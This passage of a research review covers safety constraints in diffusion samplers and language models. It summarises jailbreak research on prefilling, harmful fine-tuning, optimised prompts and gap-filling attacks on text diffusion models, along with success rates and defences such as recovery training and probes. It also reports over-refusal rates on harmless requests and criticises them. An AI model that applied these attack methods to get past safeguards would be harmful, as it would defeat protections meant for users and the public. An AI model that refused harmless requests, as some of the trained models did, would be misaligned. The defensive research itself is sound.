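The allowance e(t) starts large enough to admit the initial noise and falls to zero at the end. This lets a waypoint pass through an obstacle while the route is still vague.

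### Tightening the limit as the noise falls

Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026) build their whole method on such an allowance in *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions*. They contrast it with SafeDiffuser, but the second remedy of Xiao and colleagues already has the same form. Gadginmath and colleagues add tests on images and a proof for samplers that take separate, noisy steps.

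In most of the experiments, the allowance shrinks in proportion to the noise level. If the initial noise has h = −2, the allowance starts at 2 (plus a small margin). Halfway through, h must be at least −1, and at the end at least 0. The state therefore starts inside the relaxed limit, and the barrier rule keeps it there until the relaxed limit coincides with the real one. The sampler draws the random noise for each step before computing the correction, so no unlucky draw can break the limit. The method works with an allowed set of any shape.

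This guarantee assumes that the correction satisfies the rule exactly, but the program uses a straight-line approximation of h. The approximation errs on the safe side for the round obstacle above, because the term it leaves out is positive, but on the unsafe side for a constraint such as "stay within a set distance of the target". Gadginmath and colleagues do not bound the accumulated error but observed no violations in any finished sample.

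Enforcing the limits reduced quality only modestly. A robot that pushes a T-shaped block earned the same reward, 0.92, while violations of a smoothness limit fell from 14 per episode to none. Planning time rose from 47 to 63 milliseconds. In another test, every bedroom picture had to contain a given window at a given place, and the rest of the picture kept about 90% of its usual diversity. When the lower third of a bedroom picture had to be dark, projection at every step produced something like a strip of black tape, while the tightening barrier produced dark furniture. This comparison rests on single images.

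Gadginmath and colleagues also argue that early corrections disturb the output least. Their bound on the disturbance sums ‖u‖²/g² over the steps, where u is the correction and g is the strength of the random noise, so a correction of a given size adds less to the bound when the noise is high. The proof does not hold as printed, because it treats the correction as if the sampler had chosen it before drawing the noise. For example, if corrections moved every finished sample to the same point, the bound would be finite, but the output's true Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original distribution would be infinite.

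The intuition may still be right. When the model generated trajectories of a chaotic physical system, nearly all the correction took place above noise level 0.6. A comparison of schedules is less informative than it appears. A cubic allowance, e(t) proportional to t³, loses 87.5% of its size in the first half of the run, more than the 82% lost by the schedule that Gadginmath and colleagues recommend for tightening early. Yet they describe the cubic allowance as tightening late and blame this for its large approximation errors. They did not test a schedule that does tighten late, and image quality was practically the same under all four they tested.

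In their most useful test of timing, they switched the correction off partway through the window task, using the same starting noise each time.

| Noise level at which correction stops | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | No visible difference from correction to the end |
| 0.3 | Window and landscape remain, but the thin bars across the glass are gone |
| 0.6 | A dark frame remains in the right place, without the landscape |
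| 0.9 | No window; the model draws a headboard there |

Each part of the window lasts only if the correction continues until the model settles details of that part's size. If the correction stops at 0.6, the frame still lasts, but the exact limit is not met.

### Planning the corrections together

SafeDiffuser and the tightening barrier both choose the smallest correction that satisfies the rule at the current step. Liu, Zhang and You (2026) argue in *AegisFlow* that this is short-sighted. A waypoint may slide along the edge of an obstacle even though a slightly larger move earlier would have taken it smoothly around. Staying so close to the limit also leaves the sampler little room to pursue its goal.

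AegisFlow instead looks for the whole series of corrections u that minimizes

∫[½λ‖u‖² + βB(x, t)]dt + Ψ(x_final)

The first term charges for large corrections. B grows without limit as the state approaches the boundary, so the sampler pays for coming close as well as for crossing. Ψ measures how far the finished output falls short of the goal, and λ and β set the balance. Solving this exactly is impractical for large outputs, so Liu and colleagues run the full generation, adjust all the corrections, and repeat up to fifteen times. With constant λ, their approximate solution is

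u ≈ −(1/λ)[tβ∇B + ∇Ψ]

where t is the noise level. The weight on the barrier is therefore greatest at the start and falls to zero at the end, although ∇B itself becomes very large near the boundary.

They compared the methods in a maze with two obstacles. A positive margin means that the route stays clear of the obstacle.

| Method | Margin, obstacle 1 | Margin, obstacle 2 | Score | Acceleration |
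|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion planner, no limit | −0.825 | −0.784 | 1.572 | 86.7 |
| SafeDiffuser, basic | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1.435 | 422.9 |
| SafeDiffuser, tightening limit | −0.003 | −0.003 | 1.506 | 124.5 |
| Flow-matching planner, no limit | −0.324 | −0.904 | 1.632 | 88.5 |
| SafeFlowMatcher | 0.020 | 0.041 | 1.632 | 65.7 |
| AegisFlow | 0.049 | 0.071 | 1.635 | 50.3 |

Basic SafeDiffuser's average acceleration is almost five times that of the unconstrained planner, as one would expect if some waypoints get stuck and the route jumps. Its tightening variant removes most of that excess but violates the constraint by a tiny amount. AegisFlow keeps the widest margins and has the smoothest routes, but its goal term Ψ directly rewards smoothness in this test, so the smoothness is not due to the barrier alone. It also took 44 seconds per route, compared with 4 to 5 for SafeDiffuser and SafeFlowMatcher.

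In face editing, the limit was that a face-recognition network must still recognize the person. At settings where step-by-step correction and AegisFlow matched the text equally well (a CLIP score of 0.309) and preserved identity equally well (0.901), AegisFlow changed the rest of the picture less, with a perceptual distance from the original of 0.188 instead of 0.242. With a robot arm, AegisFlow reached the goal safely in 98% of runs, the same share as a controller that projects at every step, but in fewer moves.

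AegisFlow gives up some certainty in return. Liu and colleagues prove that the exact solution never leaves the allowed set, but note that the proof does not automatically cover the approximation their program runs. They suggest adding a step-by-step correction as a safeguard. This is the method they criticize, but it would be used only when the plan fails.

### Whether exact limits need late action

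In *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles*, Pal, Kumar and colleagues (2026) use one traffic model both to plan a car's route and to create dangerous situations for testing planners. For the second use, they make another car cut in or brake by guiding its positions late in sampling, at low noise levels, where they say refinement works best. They also double the number of sampling steps from 10 to 20 and place more of them between noise levels 0.1 and 0.0008. This seems at first to show that precise positions call for late guidance, but the late guidance is used to create test situations rather than to plan the car's route.

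The guidance worked. In 25 selected scenes, the share of runs in which the tested planner was at fault for a collision rose from 4% to 23% for one planner and 26% for another. Cutting in is a whole manoeuvre rather than a fine adjustment, but late guidance may be able to produce it because the simulation generates a new route at every moment, so small shifts add up. Pal and colleagues did not compare early with late guidance, and the approximation behind their method is usually reliable only when the sample is nearly finished. They propose a different method for their own planner, which corrects the predicted clean route at successive noise levels and can therefore undo early mistakes, but they illustrate it only with a target speed. Both methods use penalties, so neither guarantees that a route will stay within a limit.

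Exact limits need to be enforced at the end of sampling because they have no tolerance, not because they are geometric. An unconstrained last sampling step can move a waypoint one centimetre into a wall. A change of similar size rarely turns a clothed figure into a nude one, so a constraint on nudity has some tolerance. Kim and colleagues' no-return assumption, which lets their push stop early, is much harder to defend for a limit that has none.

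It is less clear how much early action an exact limit needs. As Gadginmath and colleagues describe it, SafeFlowMatcher first generates a candidate path and then corrects it in a separate phase. It scored no lower than its unconstrained model, while SafeDiffuser, which acts from the first step, scored lower than its own. A late start can therefore work if the correction has several steps to reshape the path, which Christopher and colleagues' single correction at the end did not have. When they instead applied strict projections from the start, they found a path every time, so strict early action does not always lead to traps.

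A sensible schedule enforces obstacle constraints loosely at first and exactly by the end, whereas the window experiments favour suppressing nudity strongly at first and more selectively later. These recommendations come from different models and different kinds of correction, and no study here applies both kinds of constraint to the same model over the same steps.

### Content without an exact definition

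All these guarantees depend on h. Xiao and colleagues suggest that their method could also ensure that a picture contains a particular object, such as a cat. That would require a smooth h that is positive for every picture of a cat and negative for every other picture. Nobody can write down such a function for a cat, let alone for nudity or incitement to violence. Projection has the same problem, because computing the nearest harmless picture requires a definition of harmless.

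The obvious substitute is a trained classifier. Gadginmath and colleagues tried classifiers and CLIP scores as barriers, and they failed several times. The classifier sometimes rated an unsafe sample as clearly safe, so the rule was already satisfied and the sampler corrected nothing. The theorem still held in these cases because h was positive, but h did not measure what the researchers cared about. Steering by a classifier's gradient could also make matters worse, because the sampler may raise the score without removing the unsafe content.

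Even an exactly defined image constraint is harder to enforce in Stable Diffusion, which works on a compressed representation. *Training-Free Constrained Generation With Stable Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that a limit on the image cannot be stated directly in that representation. When Gadginmath and colleagues repeated the window task on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a distinct region appeared in the right place, but it was blurred and had the wrong colours. They attribute this to the decoder, which turns the compressed representation into an image and cannot be exactly reversed. That is probably not the whole reason, because they computed the barrier on the decoded image, which does not require reversing the decoder. The model may have no compressed state that decodes to exactly that window, or the straight-line approximation may be inaccurate inside the decoder.

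Developers can still enforce an exact limit on a measurable quantity related to the harm, such as the face-recognition score in Liu and colleagues' editing test or the distance from a stored picture. Kirchhof and colleagues' shields already define the distance limit exactly, as at least r away from a given photograph. A sampler could guarantee that distance for a list of private photographs, but a mirrored copy of one of them might lie outside the shield and pass.

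## Language models: refusing at the first tokens and at any later point

Nobody can define harmful text exactly either, so developers mostly train language models to refuse harmful requests. The refusal usually comes in the first few words of the answer. If the model doesn't refuse there, or if the answer turns harmful later, its safety depends on how far into the answer the training still affects what it writes.

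### Shallow alignment

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured this depth by comparing an aligned model, which has had safety training, with the base model it came from. They took 330 harmful instructions and had a jailbroken model write a harmful answer to each. At every position k they gave both models the instruction x and the answer up to that point, y_<k. They then calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions for the next token:

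D_k = KL(π_aligned(· | x, y_<k) ‖ π_base(· | x, y_<k))

The divergence is 0 when the two models' predictions agree. Suppose the aligned model opens with a refusal 98% of the time and the base model does so 10% of the time. If we group openings into refusals and non-refusals, the divergence is about 2.2. If the aligned model later gives a certain word a probability of 52% and the base model gives it 50%, the divergence there is less than 0.001.

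For Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, two small open models, the divergence between the aligned and base versions was high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Qi and colleagues call this shallow alignment. Once a harmful answer is under way, the aligned model continues it much as the base model would.

A base model can look safe if its answers merely begin with a refusal. Base Llama gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". It had already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues. Safety training can therefore produce good test results by changing only the opening of an answer. Qi and colleagues argue that the usual training provides no incentive to learn more. People who write example answers don't write refusals that begin halfway through a harmful answer, and in reinforcement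 learning the model rarely starts a harmful answer itself, so it is rarely penalised for continuing one.

Several kinds of attack prevent the opening refusal. An attacker may write the start of the answer (prefilling), search for a prompt that makes a compliant opening likely, or sample repeatedly until one appears. When Qi and colleagues prefilled five tokens of a harmful answer, aligned Llama produced harmful text in 42.1% of cases. Prefilling resembles the handover test for image models, in which the original model ran the first sampling steps and an edited model ran the rest.

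Further training also easily undoes shallow alignment. Six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised Llama's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the predictions for the first tokens changed most. After a complete round of the same training, the rate was 88.9%, but it was only 4.6% when training included a strong penalty on changes to the predictions for the first five tokens.

### Training on recoveries

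The obvious remedy is to show the model what to do after a bad start. Qi and colleagues combined each harmful instruction x with a harmful answer h and a refusal r, then trained the model to minimise

−log π(r | x, h_≤k)

so that it learns to refuse after the first k harmful tokens. In half the examples k was 0, which is ordinary refusal training, and in the other half it was a random number from 1 to 100. The resulting text is incoherent, since it breaks off in the middle of an instruction and apologises. They used only 256 such triplets, together with harmless requests to preserve the model's normal behaviour.

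| Attack | Success before (%) | Success after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens prefilled | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| 40 harmful tokens prefilled | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Optimised prompt | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9 | 11.3 |

The divergence from the base model also rose at later positions, so the training affected more than the first few tokens. General quality fell only slightly, with the model's win rate against an older reference model dropping from 51.8% to 49.5%. Optimised prompts still succeeded, but about half as often as before.

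The order of training examples can have a similar effect. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged order with standard preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Across three models, the staged order raised average suppression of unsafe text at positions 20–100 from 3.3 to 9.0.

### Why the training stays near the start

Although developers usually train on complete refusals, models learn little from the later tokens of a refusal. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to autoregressive consistency, the tendency of a model that writes one token at a time to continue in the direction its text has already taken.

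When a model is trained to predict a token to which it already gives probability p, each update raises that token's score in proportion to 1 − p. This factor is 0.9 if a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.1, but only 0.02 if the refusal is under way and the next word already has a probability of 0.98. Training therefore mainly changes the words that begin the refusal. This also helps to explain why recovery examples work, since a refusal is unlikely after a harmful start and training therefore raises its score by more.

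Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for two common training methods, but under strong assumptions. They assume that the probability of the next token is close to 1 everywhere beyond some position. In their measurements on two Llama base models, this probability rose sharply after the opening but only to around 0.5, which leaves a considerable push at later positions. The theorem also requires a learning rate so small that the weights can change only a little in total, and it does not show that a model can learn to refuse within that limit. It is best read as explaining the direction of the effect rather than its size.

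The more practical consequence is that a refusal at the start does not protect the rest of the answer. Lyu and colleagues placed a short piece of harmful text at a random point inside a refusal and let the model continue. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B returned to the harmful subject more than 75% of the time. They then gave Llama three kinds of additional training:

- ordinary refusals
- recoveries from 50 harmful tokens at the start of the answer
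- recoveries from 50 harmful tokens inside a refusal, at whichever of 32 random positions most favoured a harmful continuation

The figures are attack success rates, in per cent.

| Training | 25 tokens at the start | 100 tokens at the start | 25 tokens inside a refusal | 100 tokens inside a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3 | 84.3 | 76.6 | 85.8 |
| Recovery at the start | 3.8 | 20.9 | 18.4 | 34.3 |
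| Recovery inside a refusal | 6.5 | 21.2 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Training models to recover from harmful text at the start of a response also helped them recover from harmful text inserted later, but much less than training on those insertions did. Both kinds of training became less reliable when the harmful start was longer than in training. Lyu and colleagues used a fixed length of 50 tokens, whereas Qi and colleagues varied it up to 100, so the fixed length may explain some of that weakness.

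### Checking again during the answer

Recovery training is meant to make every later token safe. Another approach does not change the weights and instead repeats the early check while the model writes. A chat model receives a conversation as one text, in which a short sequence of special tokens, the assistant header, marks the start of each of its answers. In training, refusals come directly after this header. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found that inserting the header again in the middle of a harmful answer often produces a refusal.

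They turned this into two methods. The first works as follows:

1. Every 100 tokens, copy the conversation up to that point.
2. Add the assistant header to the copy and generate up to 20 more tokens.
3. If these contain a refusal, return it and stop the original answer.
4. Otherwise discard the copy and continue.

The second method adds the header without generating any test text. A linear classifier, or probe, then classifies the answer as harmful or harmless from the network's internal activity at that point. Zhang and colleagues trained the probe on 600,000 samples from harmful and harmless conversations, and it classified more than 99.5% of held-out samples correctly. Probes that used the activity at the last ordinary token did consistently worse.

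The hardest test started the model's answer with up to 2,500 tokens of harmful text. The table gives results for Gemma-2-9B after 500 such tokens, on two sets of harmful requests. XSTest contains harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process.

| Method | Stopped, AdvBench (%) | Stopped, HEx-PHI (%) | Harmless requests refused or flagged, XSTest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
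| No addition | 0.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 |
| Recovery training | 58.1 | 47.0 | 12.8 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is harmful | 99.2 | 95.0 | 20.6 |
| Llama Guard 4, a separate safety model | 94.6 | 93.0 | 1.3 |
| Header and test text | 90.8 | 79.2 | 6.2 |
| Header and probe | 100.0 | 99.7 | 0.4 |

In the last column, the first two rows show the model's own refusals, and the other rows show only what the checks flagged. A service that used the probe would therefore still refuse most of the harmless requests that the model refuses by itself.

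Recovery training only partly works at this depth, and its effect wore off quickly. After 50 steps of ordinary instruction training, the recovery-trained model's refusal rate following 100 harmful tokens fell from 90% to 10%. Qi and colleagues had found that their model kept its safety better than the original during harmless fine-tuning, but the original had little ability to refuse deep into a response in the first place. With the probe, refusal stayed above 99% even after 1,000 steps.

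Attack prompts gave a similar result. Four common kinds succeeded against Gemma more than half the time on average without the probe, and 2% of the time when the probe checked every 25 tokens. These attacks were not designed to fool the probe, so an attacker who adapts to it might do better.

Zhang and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that aligned models can recognize harmful content even when this ability does not show in ordinary generation. The method that generates test text supports this, since it requires no additional training and works best on well-aligned models. The probe is weaker evidence because it is trained on labelled examples. It worked almost perfectly even on a DeepSeek model that seldom refused after the header, which could mean the network represents harmful content without any tendency to avoid it.

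Each check by the probe takes only about 25 milliseconds and 2–3 megabytes of memory, because the network has already processed the text. A separate safety model needs nearly 500 milliseconds and 938 megabytes for an answer of 10,000 tokens. But with the probe, some harmful text can appear before the next check, and the operator needs access to the network's internal activity. Anyone who runs an open model can also remove the checks.

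### One explicit decision before the answer

Developers could also make better use of the first tokens' influence on the rest of the reply. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) have the model write an assessment of what the user really wants, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then the reply. They designed this for conversations in which an attacker spreads a harmful request over several messages, so that each one looks innocent.

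They then used reinforcement learning to improve the decision in the last turn. The training conversations came from requests already known to be harmful or harmless, so a program could reward the model for the correct label without judging the reply. The reward also required a reply, because otherwise the model could have scored well by writing only "refuse". In a second version, a separate model judged the reply, and the model being trained could also decide to redirect the user to something safe.

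The table shows results for the version with the automatic reward. The first column gives the average across five test sets, and the second gives the result on the one in which people wrote the attacks.

| Model | Safe answers, average (%) | Safe answers, human attacks (%) | Harmless requests refused, XSTest (%) | Harmless requests refused, XSB (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.9 | 38.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 |
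| With the format only | 66.3 | 44.3 | 8.0 | 33.8 |
| With the format and training | 90.4 | 58.5 | 20.4 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.1 | 22.3 | 7.2 | 15.6 |
| With the format only | 71.8 | 46.9 | 14.8 | 37.9 |
| With the format and training | 93.4 | 75.2 | 26.4 | 56.8 |

Ma and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as modest, but both trained models refused more than half of the harmless requests in XSB. Human attackers still succeeded against Llama in about four out of ten conversations.

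Much of the safety comes from the decision itself. When Ma and colleagues removed it from the format and kept the assessment, safety against human attacks fell below that of the original model. Removing the assessment instead reduced safety much less but made the model refuse more harmless requests. In another test, they replaced the model's decision with their own. When they inserted "refuse", even the models without the training gave safe replies every time. When they inserted "comply", those models mostly gave harmful replies, while the trained models stayed much safer, so the training had also changed the replies.

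They also report that training changed the model's predictions most around the decision, and progressively less after it. This result is less convincing than it sounds because they scored the original model's ordinary answer, which contains no assessment or decision, and marked where the decision would normally come.

An early refusal does not make the rest of the answer safe. When Ma and colleagues forced a refusal and then added the start of a harmful reply, protection declined as the added text grew longer. Protection lasted considerably longer in the trained Llama than in the untrained one, but only slightly longer in the trained Qwen3 than in its untrained version. They exclude this attack because they assume that users control only their own messages. Under that assumption, one well-placed check can provide a lot of protection. If users can edit the model's answer or run the model themselves,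 developers also need a safeguard that acts later in the answer.

### Text diffusion models have two kinds of "early"

A text diffusion model can fill its masked positions in any order, so a word it fills in early may appear late in the answer. In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tried to separate when a word is filled in from where it appears, using two open text diffusion models, LLaDA (8 billion parameters) and Dream (7 billion).

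In ordinary refusals, the key words appeared within the first 8% of both steps and positions. To vary the position alone, the researchers put a fixed phrase, either the start of a compliant answer or a refusal, into the empty answer before the first step. They also tried the refusal on base models, which have no safety training. The figures are the percentages of answers that were unsafe.

| Position of the phrase | LLaDA, compliant phrase | Dream, compliant phrase | LLaDA base, refusal | Dream base, refusal |
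|---|---|---|---|---|
| No phrase | 1.3 | 1.9 | 86.3 | 66.5 |
| At the start | 93.9 | 74.1 | 7.7 | 10.9 |
| A quarter of the way in | 51.1 | 20.5 | 35.1 | 35.8 |
| Three quarters of the way in | 29.7 | 5.1 | 41.9 | 60.4 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that words fixed in the early generation steps affect safety wherever they appear in the response, and call this shallow-step alignment. Their results clearly support this for LLaDA, but in Dream a phrase placed three quarters of the way through the response had little effect.

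They also varied the step at which they intervened. If a refusal word was the model's most likely choice for some position at that step, they fixed the word there immediately. In the base models, this lowered the rate of unsafe answers when they did it in the earliest steps, but had little effect after about step 8. They changed nothing if no refusal word was the most likely choice for any position, so late interventions may have done less partly because there were fewer opportunities for them.

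Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *A2D*, found that safety training was similarly shallow using a different measure. They repeated Qi and colleagues' token-by-token comparison on two aligned versions of LLaDA, filling positions from left to right, in order of confidence, or at random. With all three orders, the divergence from the base model was high in the earliest steps and soon fell.

### Which positions to protect

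Xie, Song and Luo (2025), in *Where to Start Alignment?*, argue that developers should concentrate on the middle of the answer. They placed a compliant phrase at the first, 40th, 80th, 120th or 160th token of LLaDA's answers to 100 harmful questions, and attacks succeeded more often the later the phrase came. The model usually returned to a refusal when the phrase came at the start, but often abandoned its initial refusal when the phrase came in the middle.

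This is the opposite of what Wang and colleagues found in the same model. The most likely reason is that Xie and colleagues changed the wording along with the position. The phrases they put at the start only expressed agreement to help, while those in the middle introduced the next step of a procedure, which implies that earlier steps exist. Wang and colleagues used the same phrase at every position, so their result is better evidence of the effect of position. The two studies also used different questions and different judging models.

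Xie and colleagues also report that attackers can rarely control the middle of an answer. When they optimised prompts to produce a chosen phrase, they succeeded in 33% of cases at the first token and 2% at the thirtieth. LLaDA can fill in an answer in any order, but it worked almost from left to right. Their method, MOSA, therefore trains the model to write a refusal somewhere between the 20th and 60th tokens and end the answer there. They report that it substantially lowers attack success while preserving coding and mathematical ability.

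The argument fails if the attacker can write into the answer directly. Some attacks on text diffusion models supply a partly written answer with gaps for the model to fill, so the attacker controls the middle as easily as the start. An answer that ends in a refusal at the 60th token can also contain some harmful text before it.

### Aligning every position and every step

A2D, a method by Jeung and colleagues, is a counterpart to recovery training for models that don't generate tokens in a fixed order. It trains the model to refuse wherever harmful text appears. During training, they mask a random share of the tokens in a harmful answer and teach the model to predict an end-of-text token at every masked position. The share varies from almost none to all, so the examples resemble every stage of generation. For safe answers, the model learns to restore the original words.

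They applied A2D to models that already had safety training, and compared attack success rates, in per cent.

| Attack | LLaDA | LLaDA with A2D | Dream | Dream with A2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 14.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Prompt refined by another model | 77.5 | 12.3 | 11.0 | 3.8 |
| Request disguised as another task | 56.5 | 16.7 | 41.5 | 9.4 |
| Harmful start supplied | 69.6 | 1.9 | 64.0 | 0.0 |
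| Partly written answer with gaps | 82.9 | 1.3 | 84.4 | 0.0 |

A2D blocked almost all of the attacks that write part of the answer, which closely resemble its training examples. It was less effective against those that disguise the request. Scores for general knowledge and mathematics fell by less than two points, and A2D did not refuse any harmless request in XSTest.

Jeung and colleagues also use the end-of-text token as an early warning. If its probability at the first masked position is above a threshold in the first step, the program can stop at once, which made refusals up to 19.3 times faster. They combine this early check with training that covers the later steps.

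The size of these effects depends heavily on the test. For the attack with gaps, Jeung and colleagues report a success rate of 82.9% against unprotected LLaDA, while Wang and colleagues report between 8% and 40.5% on three sets of requests. The two studies used different sets of requests and judging models.

### An early push borrowed from images

*The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (Yusuf, Jiang and Park, 2026) adapts Safe Denoiser from images to text. Safe Denoiser pushes the prediction away from stored unsafe examples. In the text version, the weight of each example depends on how many of its words match those filled in so far. Requiring an exact match would eliminate an example at the first word that differs and soon leave none, so the method allows some mismatches.

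They also copied the early window, so in tests with 64 sampling steps the push acted only during about the first 18. Against one attack, which steers several positions of the answer at once, it cut the success rate on LLaDA from 45.6% to 29.6%. Against the attack with gaps, the rate fell only from 59.5% to 57.4%. With plain harmful requests, the success rate barely changed, from 4.6% to 4.2%, but the share of answers that were refusals fell from 87.4% to 6.6%. The push seems to have replaced refusals with other text that the judge did not count as harmful, which is a questionable improvement.

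The modest results fit a warning from Kim and colleagues' image research that their theory of early guidance does not cover text diffusion models that make their largest changes late. The best window also depended on the aim. When Yusuf and colleagues used the method to stop a model from repeating its training text, continuing the push for three quarters of the run worked better than stopping halfway, and the starting point hardly mattered. The longest window also reduced copying most in the image tests.

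### Fixed words and changing images

The later steps of an image generator mostly refine an existing layout. That layout often determines whether the image will contain nudity, so an early constraint can prevent it. But a language model can introduce an entirely new subject in later tokens, so a harmless opening paragraph does not determine what the tenth paragraph will contain.

Once generated, words are also harder to change than parts of an unfinished image. Even in a basic text diffusion model, only the predictions for the remaining masked positions can change, and Wang and colleagues found that these changes can undermine safety. In 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers, a refusal word was the leading candidate for one of the first 16 positions at some point, but the model settled on such a word in only 4.1% of them. This refusal signal lasted about 21 steps on average in safe answers and about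 7 in unsafe ones.

Their defence makes the refusal permanent before it fades. If refusal words stay likely, and more likely than words of agreement, for three consecutive early steps, the sampler immediately fixes one in place. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, this lowered the rate of unsafe answers from 28.8% to 23.3% for LLaDA and from 10.0% to 5.3% for Dream. Accuracy on arithmetic and news classification hardly changed, but these tasks give little reason to refuse, so they are a poor test of unnecessary refusals.

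DiffuGuard instead makes finished words changeable again, which brings text closer to image generation, where a later step can repair an earlier one. As Yusuf and colleagues describe it, the method finds unsafe passages, masks them and has the model rewrite them with harmful words made less likely. In their tests of the attack with gaps, it lowered the success rate from 61.7% to 6.4% for Dream, but only from 59.5% to 51.7% for LLaDA.

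Such repairs help only if they happen before the user sees the answer. People normally see an image after the last step, but many chat services display text as the model writes it. To correct text before users see it, a service must hold back each passage until the check is complete, which makes users wait longer.

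## Safety in multi-step reasoning

Users of reasoning models often see the answer but not the reasoning trace before it. A developer can apply a safety constraint to the start of the trace, its intermediate steps, the transition from reasoning to answering, or the answer itself. The best place depends partly on which stage determines whether the model refuses or complies.

### Whether the outcome is settled before the reasoning

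In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) argue that whether a model refuses a request is mostly determined before it has written any reasoning. They tested four open models, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B, on 2,500 harmful prompts from difficult test sets and 2,885 harmless ones. They counted a final answer as a refusal if at least three of four safety classifiers agreed.

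They first recorded the network's internal activity at the first token of the trace and trained a linear probe to predict from it whether the final answer would be a refusal or compliant. The probe's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen refusal above a randomly chosen compliant answer, so guessing would give 0.5. With a fixed cut-off, the probe's balanced accuracy was 76–88%. A probe given only the text of the first token did little better than chance.

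This control rules out the first word as the source of the signal, but not the prompt. The network has already read the whole request at that token, so the probe may only be detecting which requests the model usually refuses. A predictable outcome can also still be prevented. An image generator given an explicit prompt will predictably produce nudity, but a constraint during sampling can stop it.

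In a second test, Ri and colleagues sampled eight traces per prompt, cut each at five points from 20% to 100% of its length, and sampled eight answers from every cut. If q is the share of refusals among the eight, their measure of disagreement is

4q(1 − q)

This disagreement score is 0 when all eight answers agree and 0.44 when one differs. The average was below 0.2 at the 20% cut in every model and fell further at later cuts, whereas answers chosen by coin toss would average 0.875. However, agreement at one cut does not show that a later cut gives the same outcome. If the model answered directly from the shortened trace, all eight answers could comply at the 20% cut and all eight could refuse at 100%.

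A comparison with thinking switched off shows the value of the trace more directly. With 32 answers per prompt in each mode, the majority outcome stayed the same for 70–97% of prompts, depending on the model and the prompt set. Some outcomes did change with thinking, but no model improved on both harmful and harmless prompts. Thinking made Qwen, Olmo and Phi more compliant in general, and GPT-OSS more likely to refuse.

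Finally, three larger models labelled every sentence in 2,000 traces as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance, or neither. Only 15–34% of traces switched from one leaning to the other. For each switch, Ri and colleagues sampled 100 answers from the point just before it and 100 from the point just after. The refusal rate did not change significantly in 71–92% of cases, and about three quarters of the switches came when at least 95% of answers already fell on one side. Switches that had a significant effect nearly always moved the outcome in the direction the text suggested. Real deliberation therefore occurs only rarely. All four models studied are small by current standards, and larger ones may behave differently.

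### Prompts for which the trace decides

An average over all prompts can hide the prompts for which the answer depends on the reasoning trace. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) sampled five traces for each of 1,946 prompts and five answers from each trace. In all four models they tested, answers varied much less once the trace was fixed. For GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation with a fixed trace was only 0.003 on a compliance scale from 0 to 1.

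Researchers selected 32 prompts per model for which different reasoning traces led to different outcomes, so the request alone cannot have determined the outcome. They then resampled the rest of the trace after each sentence. The outcome often settled after the first sentence for a small Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and more gradually for GPT-OSS-20B. For one prompt asking for help with identity theft, the average compliance score was 0.98 when the trace opened with the model trying to figure out how someone might do it, and 0 when the trace opened by noting that someone was asking how to do it.

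A longer opening written by one model can also affect how safely another model answers. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models 313 harmful prompts and made them continue from the first 200 words of another model's trace, much like the handover test for image models. The safest model in the DeepSeek family normally gave safe answers to 72.2% of the prompts, but this fell to 35.1% when it continued from the least safe model's opening. The least safe model improved from 14.0% to 51.1% when it continued from the safest model's opening. A model that was already fairly safe improved only from 67.8% to 69.3%.

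### A drop just before the answer

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, found a different weak point, at the end of the trace. They trained a probe to tell refusals from ordinary answers and used it to calculate a refusal score at every position. In poorly aligned models, the score rose during the reasoning and levelled off about as high as in well-aligned ones. It then fell sharply at the last few tokens, which are the fixed text that closes the reasoning. Well-aligned models showed little or no drop.

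The probe was trained on refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones, so a high score may partly reflect a harmful subject rather than a tendency to refuse. Yin and colleagues found evidence that the drop affects behaviour by experimenting on attention heads. They identified a small set of heads that lowered the refusal score at the transition. Switching off the most influential of these, at a 3% threshold, reduced the rate of harmful answers to below 10%.

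A model's tendency to refuse can drop late even when the outcome is predictable from the first token. Ri and colleagues measured how well internal activity separates eventual refusals from eventual compliance, not how strongly it favours refusal. If a model regularly loses its tendency to refuse a certain kind of request, a probe could predict that loss from the start. Qwen3 and Phi also belong to the families in which Yin and colleagues found little or no drop.

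According to both studies, more thinking can make a model less safe. When Yin and colleagues cut the reasoning short and made the model answer, safety dropped less and the model refused more often.

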